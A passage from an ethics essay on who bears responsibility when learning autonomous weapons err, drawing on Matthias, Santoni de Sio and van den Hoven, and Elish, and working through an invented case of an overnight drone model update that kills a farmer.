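Someone chose to use the unpredictable machine, and that choice was under control. This is a strong objection to Matthias's second premise, because unpredictable individual errors can add up to a very predictable total. If 1% of the invented fleet's 1,200 hourly flags are wrong, the chance of an hour without a wrong flag is

$$0.99^{1200} \approx 0.000006$$

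or about six in a million. The official who accepts that error rate can't foresee which farmer's harvester a drone will flag, but can be almost certain that the drones will flag something wrongly within the hour.

Matthias anticipates this, saying that a statistic about how often lifts perform well is no guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. That seems wrong, because a person who knowingly exposes others to a risk is responsible for doing so, even without knowing who will be hurt. But being responsible for a risk doesn't always mean being to blame for the harm. If the official had good evidence, took precautions, and expected the drones to prevent far worse harm, a death might be tragic without being anyone's fault.

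Matthias also suggests there may have been no safer system to sell. That may be true of some lifts, but an army deciding whether to release version 8 can usually keep flying version 7.

This objection holds up best of the three when the system is updated, because every release is a new choice. It is weaker if releases go out automatically after passing a fixed set of tests, and responsibility then moves back to whoever approved the tests. With online learning, responsibility moves back further, to whoever let the drones modify themselves without knowing what the modifications would be.

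Another objection to Matthias's conclusion is that somebody can accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, call this "blank check" responsibility. A senior officer or politician would publicly agree to answer for whatever the machines do, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. Blaming someone who had no causal part in a killing would ordinarily be scapegoating, but Champagne and Tonkens think informed consent makes it fair. They claim only that Sparrow has overlooked a way to make someone responsible for the weapons, which they don't endorse.

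A minister's promise to take the blame for what a model does can cover every new version, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the model's behaviour. It could also lead to better testing, since a minister whose career depended on every release would want to see the test results. The promise may secure an apology, a resignation or compensation, but it can't make an innocent minister guilty, so a court shouldn't imprison a minister for a killing on the strength of the promise alone.

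### Tracking and tracing

It would be better to design the system so that somebody deserves the responsibility. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for this, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people control their own actions. The paper uses them to specify what is required for "meaningful human control", the phrase that campaigners brought to the Geneva talks.

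The first condition, tracking, requires the system, including the people and their screens as well as the software, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts those reasons depend on. If a vehicle is a tractor, the drone should hold fire across a wide range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it was given, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. No real system responds correctly every time, so somebody has to decide how reliable it must be.

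The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The condition fails if the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but consider its use someone else's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon.

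An operator who approves each strike partly satisfies the tracking condition, because the drone does not strike if the operator refuses. But the operator must decide quickly from what is visible, and would see no reason to refuse a strike on a tractor that looks like a tank. It is also doubtful that the tracing condition is met, because although the operator probably expects to take the blame for a bad strike, they may not know which vehicles the current version of the system confuses.

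The official who approves the model knows more about its weaknesses. The official's moral reasons affect the drones through the tests and the error limit, so the drones respond to those reasons only in situations the tests cover. But the official may feel little responsibility for a strike that someone else's unit carries out a week later, in which case the tracing condition fails.

A commander can improve tracking by setting limits, without changing the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars separate lanes if they can't interact safely with cyclists, and keeping drones away from farmland works the same way. The commander also knows the area and expects to answer for the mission. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can judge everything they would need to, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether staff could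 switch the weapon off in time.

They argue that pilots must check before take-off that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make such checks possible. A commander should likewise find out which version is on the drones and what new mistakes it makes. If the developer writes only "improved performance" in the release note, the commander can't carry out that duty.

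A system that meets both conditions can still be used to do wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the case of a commander who knows that a weapon can't comply with the law and uses it to carry out an unlawful attack. The commander has control and is therefore clearly guilty.

### The moral crumple zone

In practice, when an automated system fails, the blame often falls on whoever was nearest to it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A human in a moral crumple zone had little control over the system but takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

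One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not directly display the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which remained full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The plant's managers had neglected repeated trouble with clogged filters, which helped start the accident. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. The operators had made errors, but the headline left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant.

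Another case shows how hard it can be to judge the human's share. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly, and that its software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Prosecutors decided they had no basis to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. It wasn't unfair to blame her, since she had neglected her job, but Uber had given her a job that people predictably do badly.

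A promise to keep a human in the loop can create a moral crumple zone, because it guarantees there will be an operator to blame. The Cove's article describes an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's AI. The commander didn't build or review the model and can't fully audit it, but must take responsibility for its recommendation. The article reminds officers that they can refuse.

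### A drone updated overnight

Suppose the invented army's developer has retrained the recogniser to spot tanks under camouflage nets, and an official releases it as version 8 to the whole fleet at 1 a.m. At 6.10 a.m., a drone flags a long shape under a cloth, with a score of 0.96. The operator has 30 seconds to decide and approves the strike. It kills a farmer whose tractor was towing a trailer of hay under a tarpaulin.

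| Person | What they knew | What they didn't know | How they could have prevented the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | The new images showed many tanks under nets but hardly any covered trailers | How common such trailers were in the valley | Add pictures of covered trailers, or warn the testers |
| Tester | Version 8 made fewer errors overall but 50 new ones, six of them on covered farm vehicles | That the hay harvest had begun | Fail version 8, or put the six errors at the top of the report |
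| Releasing official | Version 8 had passed, and hidden tanks were killing soldiers | The six errors, which were on page 40 | Ask for the new errors, or try version 8 on ten drones first |
| Commander | Farmers were bringing in hay, and version 7 rarely flagged tractors | That the drones had a new model | Order the drones to hold fire near farm roads |
| Operator | The score, the image, and the recogniser's good record | That its record belonged to an older version | Refuse the strike |

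The tester knew about the trailers and the commander knew about the hay, but nobody knew about both. All five could have prevented the death, but this doesn't make them equally to blame. The operator had the last chance to stop the strike, but the least reason to. The official seems most at fault, for replacing the model on 200 drones without asking about new errors or telling the drones' commanders. Urgency is a partial excuse, though a short trial and a message to the commander would have taken little time.

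The tester deserves some blame for burying the six errors in the report, unless the army's standard form required them to go there. The trainer's omission is easier to forgive, because it is the tester's job to find such gaps. The commander did nothing obviously wrong. If the commander had received the list of new errors and ignored it, much of the blame would shift from the official to the commander.

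In the case as described, several people made ordinary, avoidable mistakes, and the learning machine made it easier for those mistakes to combine. If the testers had searched thoroughly without finding the fault, and the official had begun with ten drones, the death might have been an accident for which nobody was to blame. Matthias could then cite it as an example of his responsibility gap.

The Cove's article suggests a simple precaution. Before a strike, the operator would read out the model's identifier, the confidence score, and any warning about the data behind the recommendation. Another rule would flag targets from a recently updated model. Thirty seconds is too short to do this for every alert, but an announcement at the start of the shift could have prompted the commander to ask what version 8 did differently.

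### Moral, criminal and state responsibility

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look more uniform than it is. The official may be morally to blame for the farmer's death without being guilty of a crime. Attacking civilians is a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court only if the attacker does so intentionally, and everyone in the chain thought the target was a tank. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness. That might cover an official who had read about the six errors, knew about the hay harvest and released version 8 anyway, but not one who never read page 40. A military court could perhaps still punish the official for neglecting a duty to read the report. Command responsibility wouldn't help prosecutors, because no subordinate committed a crime.

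Killings can go unpunished even when no learning machine is involved. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, an Air Force review blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, confirmation bias and poor communication. It found no violation of the law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. Criminal law deliberately leaves many honest mistakes unpunished, since soldiers who faced prison for every error might refuse to fight. A responsibility gap in criminal law therefore isn't always a defect, but an army could exploit it by dividing the work so finely that nobody knows enough to be guilty.

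Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything the members of its armed forces do, even if nobody has identified a guilty individual. It must also pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. GIGA (2026), a paper from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies, argues that the law cannot assign responsibility when no single person understands or controls an autonomous weapon well enough. This is a serious problem for prosecuting individuals, but it does not remove the state's responsibility.

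There still has to be a violation, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. The Protocol requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The army could argue that the commander and the operator acted reasonably on what they knew. The farmer's family could reply that the army as a whole had the facts, since its tester had recorded the fault and its commander knew about the hay. The family's argument seems stronger, because otherwise an army could escape responsibility by failing to pass on warnings. But the law usually judges an attack by the information available to the people who decided on it, so it's unclear whether a court would agree with the family.

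The family might never find a court willing to hear the case. States often pay compensation without going to court or admitting that they broke the law. The United States, which called its bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade a mistake, agreed to pay $28 million for the damage and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. Sparrow thinks relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why that person acted. The army could tell the farmer's family this only if it had kept the test report, the release order and a record of which version was on the drone.
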